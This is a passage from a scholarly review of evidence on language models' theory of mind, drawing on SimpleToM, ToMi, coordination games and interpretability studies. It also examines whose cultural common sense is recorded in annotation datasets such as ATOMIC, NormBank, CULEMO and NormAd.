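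- *coherent*, which means that they combine beliefs, wants and costs in a systematic way;
- *abstract*, which means that the same principles apply in situations that look different;
- *consistent*, which means that the beliefs it infers from an action are ones from which it would have predicted that action.

The principles needn't be human ones. A model with strange ideas about people could still qualify if it applied them throughout.

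### The dispute over early models

In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) tested three sizes of GPT-3 on Social IQa and ToMi. On Social IQa, the largest version scored 55%, more than 30 points below people. It did better on questions about the person who acts than on questions about others. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracey's children, and the question is what Tracey will want to do next. GPT-3 answered that Tracey would save up for a vacation, which would be a sensible answer for Aubrey. The correct answer was that Tracey would let Aubrey know she was grateful.

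The 55% probably understates what GPT-3 could do, because Sap and colleagues didn't show it the alternative answers. The ToMi result is harder to dismiss. Given a few examples, GPT-3 correctly answered 90% to 100% of the questions about where an object was, but only 55% to 60% of those about where someone thought it was. Guessing would give 50%. The scoring method was the same for both kinds of question, so it can't explain the gap. Faulty gold answers can't explain it either, unless they were far more common in this set than in the one Mousavi and colleagues checked. Sap and colleagues also found that GPT-3 tended to name the object's most recent location, which is the first rule in the table above.

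They concluded that making models larger was probably not the best way to give them social intelligence, because the smaller versions of GPT-3 had done only slightly worse than the largest.

Soon afterwards, Michal Kosinski claimed almost the opposite. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), he reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic theory-of-mind tests for children and clinical patients without being trained to do so. He proposed that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

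Critics replied that the classic tests and their answers were common in the models' training data, so the models might have remembered them. When Tomer Ullman made small changes that altered the right answer, such as making a container transparent, the models did much worse. If the suitcase in Nathan's story were clear plastic, he would see the banana in it when he came back. A model that still answered "basket" would probably be following the familiar pattern of the story. Natalie Shapira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a paper whose title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements.

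The altered story also tests knowledge of materials, because the model has to work out that Nathan can see through plastic. A model might track beliefs well and still miss that detail. But passing the standard version is still weak evidence that the models track beliefs, since memory of similar stories would explain both why they passed it and why they failed the altered one.

James Strachan and colleagues then compared models with people in a 2024 study, which Van Duijn and colleagues cite among those showing that leading models do as well as people on a range of tests. Van Duijn and colleagues also conclude that the early claims of spontaneous emergence aren't supported by tests designed to be difficult. Both conclusions can be true, because a test that measures how well a child understands minds may not do so for a model trained on thousands of descriptions of that test.

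ExploreToM, a newer test, uses a program to search for stories in which characters' beliefs are hard to track. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on it. Fine-tuning on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 points, which suggests that models can learn to track beliefs in stories of this kind, though it doesn't show that they could do so in a novel.

The models behind these results date from 2020 to 2024, and later models make almost no mistakes on simple questions about what a character knows. This weakens the 2022 case for pessimism about larger models, though the later models also differed in their training.

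### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A model may know what a character believes and still fail to use that knowledge. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with stories of two sentences. In one, a tube of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
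2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

The shopper can't see into the tube, so she doesn't know about the mould. She will therefore pay, which is reasonable. The story never uses words such as "sees" or "thinks", which might signal that beliefs matter. A model needs background knowledge that the tube is opaque and that shoppers don't open it before paying.

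The researchers chose ten kinds of situation in which one person lacks information, such as buying second-hand goods with hidden faults. Language models wrote 3,600 stories about these situations, and three people checked each one. The researchers kept only the 1,147 stories that all three accepted in every respect. The checkers had to agree, for instance, that the action marked correct made sense only if the character didn't know the hidden fact.

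The 2026 version of *SimpleToM*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR, covers 21 models. Ten scored over 95% on awareness. The table shows six of the 21. Guessing would score 50% in every column.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
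| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always answered that people like Mary didn't know the hidden fact. But in more than a third of the stories, it predicted that they would act as if they did, and in 60% it judged their ordinary behaviour unreasonable. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently judged the characters by facts that only the reader had. Their judgment scores are too far below 50% to be explained by guessing.

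Gu and colleagues conclude that models can infer mental states but struggle to apply them. The low behaviour scores support the second claim well, but the evidence for the first is weaker. The main character is always unaware of the hidden fact, so a model that answered "no" to every awareness question would score 100%. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the comparison, scored 91.8% on awareness, while the version three times its size scored 62.1%. A tendency to answer "no" would explain the smaller model's higher score better than a better understanding of minds would.

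SimpleToM therefore needs a true-belief control of the kind described above. In a matching story, Mary could open the tube and look inside before walking to the cashier. A strong model would probably say that she knows about the mould, but the published scores don't show whether it would.

The judgment question has the same weakness in reverse, since the right answer is always that the behaviour was reasonable. A model could also take the question to mean "Is it a good idea to buy mouldy crisps?" Gu and colleagues tried other wordings on three strong models, and all the scores stayed below 50%. This makes a misunderstanding less likely, but the models may still be generally reluctant to approve of anything involving mould, snakes or contaminated medicine.

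They also report that people answer the three kinds of question more consistently than models do. We should expect this, because three people approved every story, but it still shows that the questions make sense to human readers.

### Reminders and longer reasoning

Gu and colleagues tried several ways of helping three of the models. In one, they showed the model the awareness question and its own answer before asking the next question. In another, they told it to think step by step.

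| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, no help | 49.5% | 58.2% | 67.0% |
| Behaviour, reminder | 82.8% | 89.5% | 96.9% |
| Behaviour, step by step | 62.8% | 57.2% | 77.2% |
| Judgment, no help | 15.3% | 10.0% | 24.9% |
| Judgment, reminder | 42.2% | 25.8% | 84.1% |
| Judgment, step by step | 39.2% | 35.2% | 39.4% |

The reminder contained only what the models had already worked out, yet it greatly improved their predictions. They must therefore have been able to use the information once they were given it, but had often failed to recognise that it was relevant. With the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did well on judgment, but the other two models still condemned most of the characters.

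Asking for step-by-step reasoning was less effective because a model can reason at length about the wrong thing. In one story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o's response listed the facts in order and noted that helping with the toolbox would put the neighbour at risk. It concluded that he would keep his distance and alert animal control, without addressing how he could have known about the snake.

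More reasoning doesn't reliably solve this. When Gu and colleagues allowed o1 more reasoning, its behaviour score rose only from 58.8% to 60.2%, well within the margin of error. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gong and colleagues in which accuracy on three other tests tended to fall as models reasoned for longer, though nobody yet knows why. Van Duijn and colleagues also describe a method in which a model proposes several hypotheses about what a character believes and compares them with what the character does. This helped more than unguided reasoning, which fits the effect of the reminder.

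The failure on judgment would matter most if people relied on a model to assign blame. Gu and colleagues imagine an artificial judge in the case of Alice, who packs her husband a lunch with carrots, not knowing that they carry dangerous bacteria, and he dies after eating them. If the judge assumed that Alice knew about the bacteria because it did itself, it would treat an accident as a crime. The judge would need to know what she believed to describe what she had done, though that wouldn't settle every moral question about the case.

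### Predicting others and acting on the prediction

All three SimpleToM questions are about somebody else, so the model never has to choose an action of its own. Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict other people's thoughts or behaviour, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to those predictions. Van Duijn and colleagues explain the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If an opponent always plays rock, a person will soon predict rock and play paper. A model with only literal theory of mind might predict rock correctly and then play scissors.

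Functional theory of mind matters less for understanding a story than for taking part in a conversation or working with other people. Memorization is also harder to mistake for skill in a game against an opponent who reacts.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play two games against computer programs. In the first, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer, who is also trying to predict the employee. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less.

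The second game was rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, because models have habits associated with the usual names. The opponents ranged from a program that didn't reason about the player to one that anticipated the player's attempts to predict it. People did slightly worse as the opponents became more sophisticated. GPT-5 outperformed people at every level and did better against the harder opponents.

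This is good evidence that GPT-5 can adapt its behaviour to an opponent. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5 attributes beliefs to the opponent, because a player who is very good at finding patterns in a sequence of letters could also beat a program. Sohail and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by fitting mathematical models of different strategies to the choices. In the employee game, GPT-5's choices best fitted a strategy that considers how one's own actions influence the opponent. But this strategy describes GPT-5's play only roughly, since a simulated player using it changed its choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5.

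A model can do better in a game without understanding the other player. The researchers also prompted the three weaker models to predict the employer's choice before making their own, and all three then earned much more. GPT-4.1 caught up with people and predicted the employer better than chance. Gemini's earnings rose by more than half, but its predictions were right less often than a coin toss, so it can't have profited from understanding the employer. Groups that changed their choices more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped Gemini mainly by making it less predictable.

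Persuasion raises a similar problem. *Large language models persuade without planning theory of mind* describes experiments in which models changed people's beliefs more successfully than human persuaders did. The study suggests that rhetoric can persuade people without explicit reasoning about what they think, so a model's skill at persuasion is poor evidence that it understands them.

### Choosing the same word

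Cooperating can require people to separate their own knowledge from somebody else's even more clearly. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. A *Schelling point*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, is a choice that people converge on because it stands out to all of them.

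Suppose one copy plays a baker and the other a chemist, and the list, invented for this example, is "bread", "beaker", "mixture" and "house". The best choice depends on what each character knows.

| What the players know | Expected choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's job | mixture | It suits both jobs |
| The baker knows that the other is a chemist, but the chemist doesn't know about the baker | beaker | The chemist can only go by her own job, and the baker knows this |
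| Neither knows the other's job | house | It doesn't depend on either job |

The prompts also told both players what each of them knew, so the chemist in the second row knew that the baker would take her ignorance into account.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten sets of words. In the first two situations, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time. Most of the other models made it only about 20% to 30% of the time in the second situation. They often failed because the player with more information acted as if the other had it too, which resembles the mistake about Mary. In the third situation, even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew.

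Some of these failures are debatable. Players who know nothing about each other have no compelling reason to pick "house", since nobody has told them how the list was made. Two sensible people might also fail, but the study compared only models. The researchers work at Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the word lists and graded every model's reasoning, including its own. The word it chose as suiting both jobs became the expected answer, which may have given it an advantage in the first situation. That can't easily explain the results in the second, where the expected word is the one for the chemist's job. Most of the weaker models were small, with between one billion and 31 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about other companies' leading models.

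### Apples, oranges and films

None of these tests shows directly whether a model has a single theory behind its answers. Muchovej and colleagues looked for one in GPT-4o with a situation so simple that they could test every possible case. Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he may dislike one of the fruits. GPT-4o is asked which container he will open. There are 243 combinations of beliefs, preferences and actual contents.

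If Jason acts sensibly, he opens the nearby box unless he believes that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds something better. GPT-4o's predictions matched this rule more closely than they matched simpler rules that ignored beliefs, preferences or distance. The researchers took this as a sign of coherence. But the box is the sensible choice in 85% of cases, so a model could do quite well by nearly always predicting that Jason will open it.

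They then moved Jason to a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or an action romance. The genres replace the fruits, and waiting replaces walking. If GPT-4o applied the same principles in both stories, its predictions for matching cases should have been almost identical, but their correlation was only 0.48. GPT-4o also had to infer beliefs or preferences from Jason's choice. Its inferences about beliefs were fairly similar across the two stories, with a correlation of 0.78, but the correlation for preferences was only 0.18.

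The fruit and film worlds are less alike than Muchovej and colleagues claim. Jason can take an orange from a mixed basket and leave the apples, but he can't watch only the romantic half of an action romance. If he hates action films, he might reasonably skip a mixed film that starts soon and wait for a pure romance, though he would never walk 50 steps just to avoid a box that contained some oranges. A perfectly rational reasoner who made this distinction would choose the distant option in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and preferences about fruit, and in 6 of the 27 about films. Its predictions for the two worlds would therefore correlate at about 0.78 instead of 1. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is still well below that, but part of its shortfall from 1 may come from the study's design.

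The test of consistency avoids this problem because it compares answers within one world. Muchovej and colleagues used two versions. The stricter one applies Bayes' rule, which turns predictions into inferences:

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) × P(m)

Here *m* is the mental state the model has to infer, *a* is Jason's action, and *n* is his other mental states. A belief is likely if it was plausible to begin with and would probably have led to what Jason did. The other version is more lenient. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he likes oranges, the researchers add that preference to the story and ask what he will do. The answer should be that he walks to the basket.

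GPT-4o fell short on both versions in both worlds. This is the best evidence in the study that its predictions and explanations didn't come from a single theory. However, the researchers compared GPT-4o with rules and not with people, so we don't know whether people would be consistent enough to pass. They expect other models to fail too, but this is a guess because they tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024.

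### Looking inside the network

If a language model has a theory of minds, it should be detectable in the model's internal workings. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for components that models use both for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the understanding of what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Recognising irony, for example, requires a listener to consider what the speaker really thinks, so a model with a general understanding of minds would probably use it for both.

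The researchers first compared the scores of 48 open models on the two kinds of task. Models that were better at one were usually better at the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Because better models tend to do better at everything, they then examined 20 of the models from the inside, using a method from brain research:

1. They gave each model pairs of similar stories, only one of which required reasoning about minds. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. In its counterpart, a printed bus timetable is out of date. Both contain outdated information, but only Tom has a false belief.
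2. They recorded the model's *units*, the individual numbers that it computes at each layer, and found those whose values differed most between the two kinds of story.
3. They set these units to zero, at most 1% of the total, and tested the model again.
4. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of units that had responded least.

Switching off the selected units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than switching off the other units did. Scores on two general language tests did not clearly drop. These results fit the idea that theory of mind and pragmatics share components. But one of the six predictions failed, because pragmatics scores did not fall reliably more than general language scores. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence suggestive, which seems right.

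The shared components may also do something more basic, which is to record where things are, and theory of mind and pragmatics might both depend on that record. Switching the components off had a similar effect on a task that requires keeping track of objects as they move but not reasoning about minds. A model has to track where Tom's keys are before it can work out where he thinks they are.

### What each definition allows us to say

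On the behavioural definition, the answer depends on the task. Leading models since 2024 can usually say what a character in a short English story knows, but models up to GPT-5 often fail to use that knowledge when they predict or judge the character's behaviour, unless reminded of it. In interactive games, GPT-5 matched or beat people, and Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated well with a copy of itself. GPT-5 was good at the games but bad at judging Mary fairly, so success in the games doesn't show that a model would also judge her fairly.

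If understanding minds means having a causal model of them, there is evidence that one version of GPT-4o lacks this understanding. There is also weak evidence that open models of up to 72 billion parameters reuse some of the same components across tasks. Both findings can be true, because a network could reuse components and still apply them inconsistently. It is unknown whether the strongest models of late 2026 have a coherent theory of minds.

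The difference between the definitions has practical consequences. If a model will only read stories like those it has passed tests on, only its behaviour matters. But a model that learns norms from stories will meet unfamiliar situations, where a coherent theory would be a much stronger reason to trust its inferences than high scores on familiar tests.

The bus story could be a more useful test for that purpose than another story about a moved banana. Researchers could write one version in which the coat hides Dana's cast and one in which everyone can see it, then ask the same model what the passengers believe, how they will react, and what rule their reaction supports. A model that tracks beliefs should predict disapproval only when the coat hides the cast. It should also infer the same rule from both versions, that people who can stand should offer their seats to those who can't. If it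 inferred a different rule when the passengers disapproved, it would have confused what they believed with what the story says is true.

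## Whose common sense do these resources record?

A model could infer exactly what each passenger on Dana's bus saw and still misinterpret their stares. Passengers stare at someone for keeping her seat only where people expect her to give it up, and what a model learns about such expectations depends partly on whose answers it was trained on.

### Who supplied the answers

Workers on Mechanical Turk, writing in English, supplied most of the answers in Story Commonsense, ATOMIC and Social IQa. We can't tell from this alone where they lived, because the site had many workers in both the United States and India. Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020) chose to compare those two countries partly for that reason in *Toward an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) hired only English speakers living in the United States for a later collection,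 *NormBank*.

Researchers can also measure whose views a set of labels matches. For *NLPositionality* (2023), 612 people rated 300 everyday actions from Social Chemistry, an English collection of judgments about acceptable behaviour. The original labels agreed best with people who grew up in English-speaking countries (a correlation of 0.76), had been to college (0.74), were aged 20 to 30 (0.74) or were white (0.73). A model that learns from these labels will tend to share these groups' views, though the correlations don't prove that members of these groups wrote the labels.

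Americans also disagree among themselves. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, had 2,046 US residents rate 4,407 statements, 697 of them from ATOMIC. About 23 people rated each one, saying whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most others would. The researchers combined the two answers into a score for how commonsensical a statement is:

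score = √(2 × |p − 0.5| × a)

Here p is the share of people who agreed, and a is the share who correctly predicted the majority's view. For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to, so the score is √(0.73 × 0.95), or 0.83. When the researchers split the raters randomly into two halves, the halves' scores had a correlation of only 0.60. Some of the mismatch is chance, since each half had only about 11 ratings per statement. But because random halves also differ, a difference between two countries' answers isn't necessarily cultural.

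### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that a fifth of all workers read a scene differently because of where they grew up. (The number is invented.) If three randomly chosen workers vote, the minority reading wins only when at least two of them hold it:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 0.10

The probability falls to about 6% with five voters and to less than one in 2,000 with 25. Adding voters makes a gold answer more stable, but it also makes the data less likely to contain any trace of the minority.

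Such differences can be systematic. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 506 people rated the politeness of emails. Black raters found the same messages more polite than Asian raters did, and people with college degrees found them less polite than people who had only finished high school did. Assigning each email a single gold rating would mean treating these differences as noise.

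Annotators in the minority sometimes know more than the majority. One NormBank annotator wrote that honouring one's ancestors is normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, apparently unfamiliar with the tradition, marked it as unexpected. If a third annotator hadn't known the tradition either, the two could have outvoted the one who did.

It is harder to say how much of the disagreement on existing benchmarks is cultural. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that people chose Social IQa's gold answer only 68% of the time, well below what the benchmark's creators reported. The gold answers therefore aren't universal, but this doesn't show that nationality is the reason, since ambiguous questions probably explain part of the disagreement.

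### Customs, reactions and norms

People from different places can differ in at least three ways. They may have different *customs*, meaning what they usually do, such as how long they celebrate a wedding. They may react differently to the same act, for example feeling guilty or indifferent after leaving no tip. They may also follow different norms, so that one group requires an act that another considers optional or rude.

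These differences don't always occur together. Diners in two cities might tip equally often, but only those in one city would feel guilty about not tipping. Two societies might agree that guests should show appreciation for a meal but disagree about whether an empty plate shows it. A study of customs therefore can't establish whether reactions or norms also differ.

### Weddings and funerals in two countries

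Acharya and colleagues wanted to extend ATOMIC to events that vary between cultures. They chose six rituals common enough to compare: births, coming of age, weddings, funerals, birthdays and New Year. Each participant described a typical ritual "in your society", including how long it lasts, how many people are involved and who the three most important are. They then answered 11 questions about each of these three people, such as what the person needs to do beforehand and how they feel afterwards. Most of the questions were adapted from ATOMIC.

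The researchers collected 77 responses, 38 from Indians and 39 from Americans, with at least five for each ritual in each group.

| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a wedding | a few hours | several days |
| Wedding guests | fewer than 100 | several hundred |
| Third most important person at a wedding | bride's mother | groom's mother |
| Length of a funeral | a few hours | 13 days |
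| Most important people at a birth | mother, father, doctor | father, mother, family |

The answers about brides are closest to social commonsense. Americans said that a bride would be busy with plans and dresses. Indians mentioned cultural aspects of the wedding and said that she might have to get to know the groom's family, and possibly the groom. A model with only the American answers might infer that something was wrong if an Indian bride was nervous about meeting her husband.

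Acharya and colleagues call their sample too small for statistics, and it may not represent India well. Seventeen participants gave Tamil as their native language and only seven gave Hindi, though far more Indians speak Hindi. The survey was in English, and "funeral" may have meant the ceremony to Americans and the whole period of mourning rites to Indians. But chance is unlikely to explain the difference between a wedding that lasts an afternoon and one that lasts several days. The study is good evidence that some customs differ, but it provides very little evidence about reactions or norms.

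### The same event, different feelings

*CULEMO* (Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied reactions directly. At least five native speakers in each of six countries answered 400 questions of the form "How would you feel when…?", choosing from joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. The majority answer in each country was treated as the correct answer for that country. The table shows four of the questions, with the answers GPT-4 gave when told which country it lived in.

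| Event | US | UAE | Germany | Ethiopia | India | Mexico | GPT-4, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You didn't tip the waiter | guilt | neutral | neutral | guilt | guilt | guilt | guilt |
| Someone insults a person's religion | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | neutral | anger | anger |
| Your parents arrange your marriage without asking you | anger | anger | neutral | neutral | neutral | neutral | anger |
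| A medical school accepts you | joy | joy | neutral | joy | joy | joy | joy |

The share of questions on which two countries had the same gold answer ranged from 29% (Germany and India) to 55% (the UAE with either Germany or Ethiopia). Those figures probably exaggerate the cultural differences. The German answer in the last row, for example, is unlikely to mean that Germans don't care about getting into medical school. German annotators may have been quicker to choose "neutral", which was a common answer in Germany and the UAE. Majorities among five people are also unstable, so two panels from the same country would disagree on some questions too.

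GPT-4's uniform answers are still a weakness, because it gave them even where the panels differed. When English prompts named the country, its accuracy ranged from 40% for India to 64% for Mexico. Belay and colleagues tested only models from 2024 or earlier.

*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (2026) reports a similar test, in which models labelled the emotions in people's own accounts of events. Here too, telling a model which country the writer came from changed its accuracy only slightly and inconsistently. The accounts may already have contained enough information to identify the emotions, since people who describe an upsetting event usually explain why it upset them.

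### Three ways to collect norms

NormBank has about 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting, such as a café or a bus, and to conditions that can include a person's role and age, the time of day or the country. GPT-3 suggested roles and behaviours for each setting, and crowd workers described when each behaviour would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". For example, drinking coffee in a café is expected of a customer but not of a barista at work. NormBank can therefore represent exceptions that ATOMIC's short events leave out. An entry about keeping one's seat on a bus could have one label for healthy adults and another for people with broken legs.

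However, the labels mix customs with norms. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do. If most passengers in some city kept their seats although they knew they shouldn't, no label would fit. The country given in an entry is also weaker evidence of local norms than it seems, because Americans filled it in. An entry about Cambodia may reflect what a Cambodian American knows or what a worker in Ohio imagines.

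Outside raters judged only 55% of a sample of the workers' entries fully correct, and accepted 61% of the entries GPT-3 wrote after seeing a few examples. Ziems and colleagues found that GPT-3 wrote about more typical situations, which may have been easier for raters to accept. They attribute disagreements among annotators to differences in age, profession and worldview. A small language model trained on NormBank chose the right label for new combinations 75% of the time.

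*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) started from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website whose authors interview community members around the world. GPT-4 turned the site's etiquette advice for 75 countries into 2,633 short stories that don't mention a place. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model being tested has to judge whether this was acceptable, given one of three kinds of help.

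| The model is told | What it still has to work out |
|---|---|
| The country is Egypt | How Egyptians regard an empty plate |
| The country is Egypt, and guests should appreciate the host's effort | Whether an empty plate shows appreciation there |
| It is correct to leave a little food, as a sign of abundance and appreciation | Only that Michael left none |

The gold answer is that Michael's behaviour was not acceptable. The second kind of help can mislead a model, because in many places guests show appreciation by emptying their plates. Knowing Michael's intention isn't enough either. He meant to please his host, so even a model that understood his mind perfectly would still need to know the local norm.

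When Rao and colleagues gave models the rule, GPT-4 was right 88% of the time, though it had an advantage because it had written the stories. The best models scored 59% to 63% with the country and the value, and 51% to 56% with the country alone. People scored 96% with the rule. They scored 92% with the country and the value, but in that test graduate students from India, China and South Korea judged only 36 stories, 12 from each country.

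Part of the models' difficulty comes from a third possible answer, "neutral", for stories to which the rule doesn't apply. In one such story, Alex is eating at a friend's house in Mexico and offers some of the food to an unexpected guest. Most people would call this acceptable, but the gold answer is "neutral" because the rule is about complimenting the food. A model given only the country with the story can't tell that the test is about compliments, so its low score on these stories is weak evidence about its knowledge of Mexico.

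Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) built *CultureBank* from social media. They took 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts tagged "culturaldifference" or "cultureshock", and used language models to find claims about how people behave. They then grouped similar claims and kept groups of at least five claims. This produced about 12,000 descriptions, such as that people in Japan don't tip. Reddit provided another 11,000. Each description has an agreement level, which is 0.8 if four of five commenters support it.

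Agreement levels are an improvement on a single gold answer, but the commenters aren't a representative sample of any country's people. They write in English, and many are visitors. People also post about what surprised them, so the collection has its own reporting bias and will contain little that two cultures share. When annotators checked 200 descriptions, they found related information online for about 94%. That shows that other people say the same thing, but not that the descriptions are accurate, since people repeat stereotypes too.

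Shi and colleagues then asked models for advice on situations related to the descriptions, and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies reflected those descriptions. GPT-4 itself scored 66. The open model Mixtral scored 67, and further training on CultureBank raised that to 69, so the collection added little by this measure.

### How current models do across 90 societies

The best recent evidence on norms comes from Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling's *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026). They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours, such as kissing, talking and reading a newspaper, in each of ten situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating in each society.

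The researchers separately measured how large the models predicted the differences between societies to be and whether the models ordered the societies correctly. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour −1, 0 and 1. Predictions of −0.4, 0 and 0.4 have the right order but only 40% of the real spread, while predictions of 1, 0 and −1 have the right spread but the wrong order.

The four models did badly on both. Their predictions had 43% to 49% of the spread in the survey, and their average correlation with the real ratings across societies was 0.23 to 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, the models are least accurate about the minor rules that writers seldom mention.

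Most of the survey's participants were students, who may not represent their societies. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict only students' answers, its accuracy barely improved. People in some societies may also give higher ratings to everything, in which case the measured differences would partly reflect how people use the scale. That could explain some of the missing spread, but not why the models so often put societies in the wrong order.

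Asking the models in the local language helped modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

Models' factual knowledge of cultures is also uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States and 12% of those about Ethiopia.

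### Do country labels create stereotypes?

Labelling a common habit "Indian" or "Egyptian" can imply that all Indians or Egyptians share it. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) gives examples of a language model answering as people of different nationalities. Asked about unfinished homework, the model answered "shame" as a Ghanaian, citing respect for elders, and "anxiety" as a Zambian, citing trouble with teachers. Nothing in the event explains the difference. The answers might reflect real patterns, but only Ghanaians and Zambians could confirm that.

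Common sense also varies within countries. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, asked five people in each of five Indian regions the same 611 questions about everyday life. For 132 questions, at least four of the five participants in every region agreed on an answer, but the answer was the same across all five regions for only 52 of these (39%).

The researchers conclude that cultural commonsense in India is mostly regional. Their strict comparison exaggerates the differences because it counts overlapping answers, such as "silk" and "silk and cotton", as different. Similarly, when asked about a gift to new parents, respondents in the North said jewellery and those in the South said bangles, a type of jewellery. Other differences are real, such as a harvest festival that involves bull-taming in the South but kite-flying in Central India. Models from 2024 and 2025,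 including GPT-5.2, gave fully correct regional answers only 13% to 21% of the time, though they scored about 50% when partly correct answers earned half a point.

Acharya and colleagues accept that work like theirs could reinforce stereotypes, and Rao and colleagues say that the Cultural Atlas records only each country's dominant culture. Collecting answers by smaller region helps somewhat, but in Madhusudan and colleagues' study even the region with the most internal agreement had no gold answer for about 30% of the 515 questions they kept. Reporting how many people gave each answer is better, and CultureBank's agreement levels are an attempt to do this. Rao and colleagues also suggest letting users state their own norms, so that models don't have to infer them from nationality.

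Removing the labels wouldn't make a model neutral. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, the models' ratings closely resembled their ratings for the United States. This default reflected how the models represented Americans, since the ratings weren't especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A label that is right about most people may be less misleading than an unstated default, provided that the model drops the label when new information contradicts it.

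### Does translation carry the old assumptions along?

If researchers translate Social IQa into Hindi and keep its gold answers, they test whether a model knows what the original workers thought. Belay and colleagues avoided this by translating their questions before anyone had answered them. Native speakers checked the translations, and people in each country then answered the questions.

This fixes the answers but not the choice of questions or categories. Belay and colleagues note that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and Amharic no exact term for surprise. Their list of emotions puts shame under guilt, so it can't show whether people in one country feel ashamed in situations where people in another feel guilty.

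Local people can also write a test from the start. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes early English tests as often Western-centric and uses two locally written alternatives: IndoCulture, which covers eleven Indonesian provinces, and ArabCulture. Questions written for one place are more likely to cover what matters there, including norms that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about, but a shared set of questions makes it easier to compare countries.

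### Which inferences seem widely shared?

Inferences that depend mainly on the human body should hold almost anywhere. An old man with a cane may fall if a bus brakes, regardless of how the passengers think he should be treated. Nguyen and colleagues found that people in the United States agreed more on facts than on opinions, and more on the physical world than on social life. Social knowledge is probably no more uniform across countries than within one.

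Some social inferences also seem to hold across cultures when they are general enough. Five of the six panels in Belay and colleagues' study chose joy for getting into medical school, and the exception was probably due to the "neutral" option. Americans and Indians both named the bride, the groom and their parents as the important people at a wedding. Even someone who would have left food on the plate can easily understand Michael's wish to please his host. People may share many such aims and feelings while disagreeing about which actions serve or offend them, but these are only a few examples.

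A direct test would give the same ATOMIC events to two separate panels in each of several countries. If Indian and American answers for an inference differed no more than those of two American panels, that inference would be a good candidate for common sense in both countries. Panels would probably agree more across countries on what X needed to do first than on how others reacted.

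## Does knowing intentions and consequences help a model find the norm in a story?

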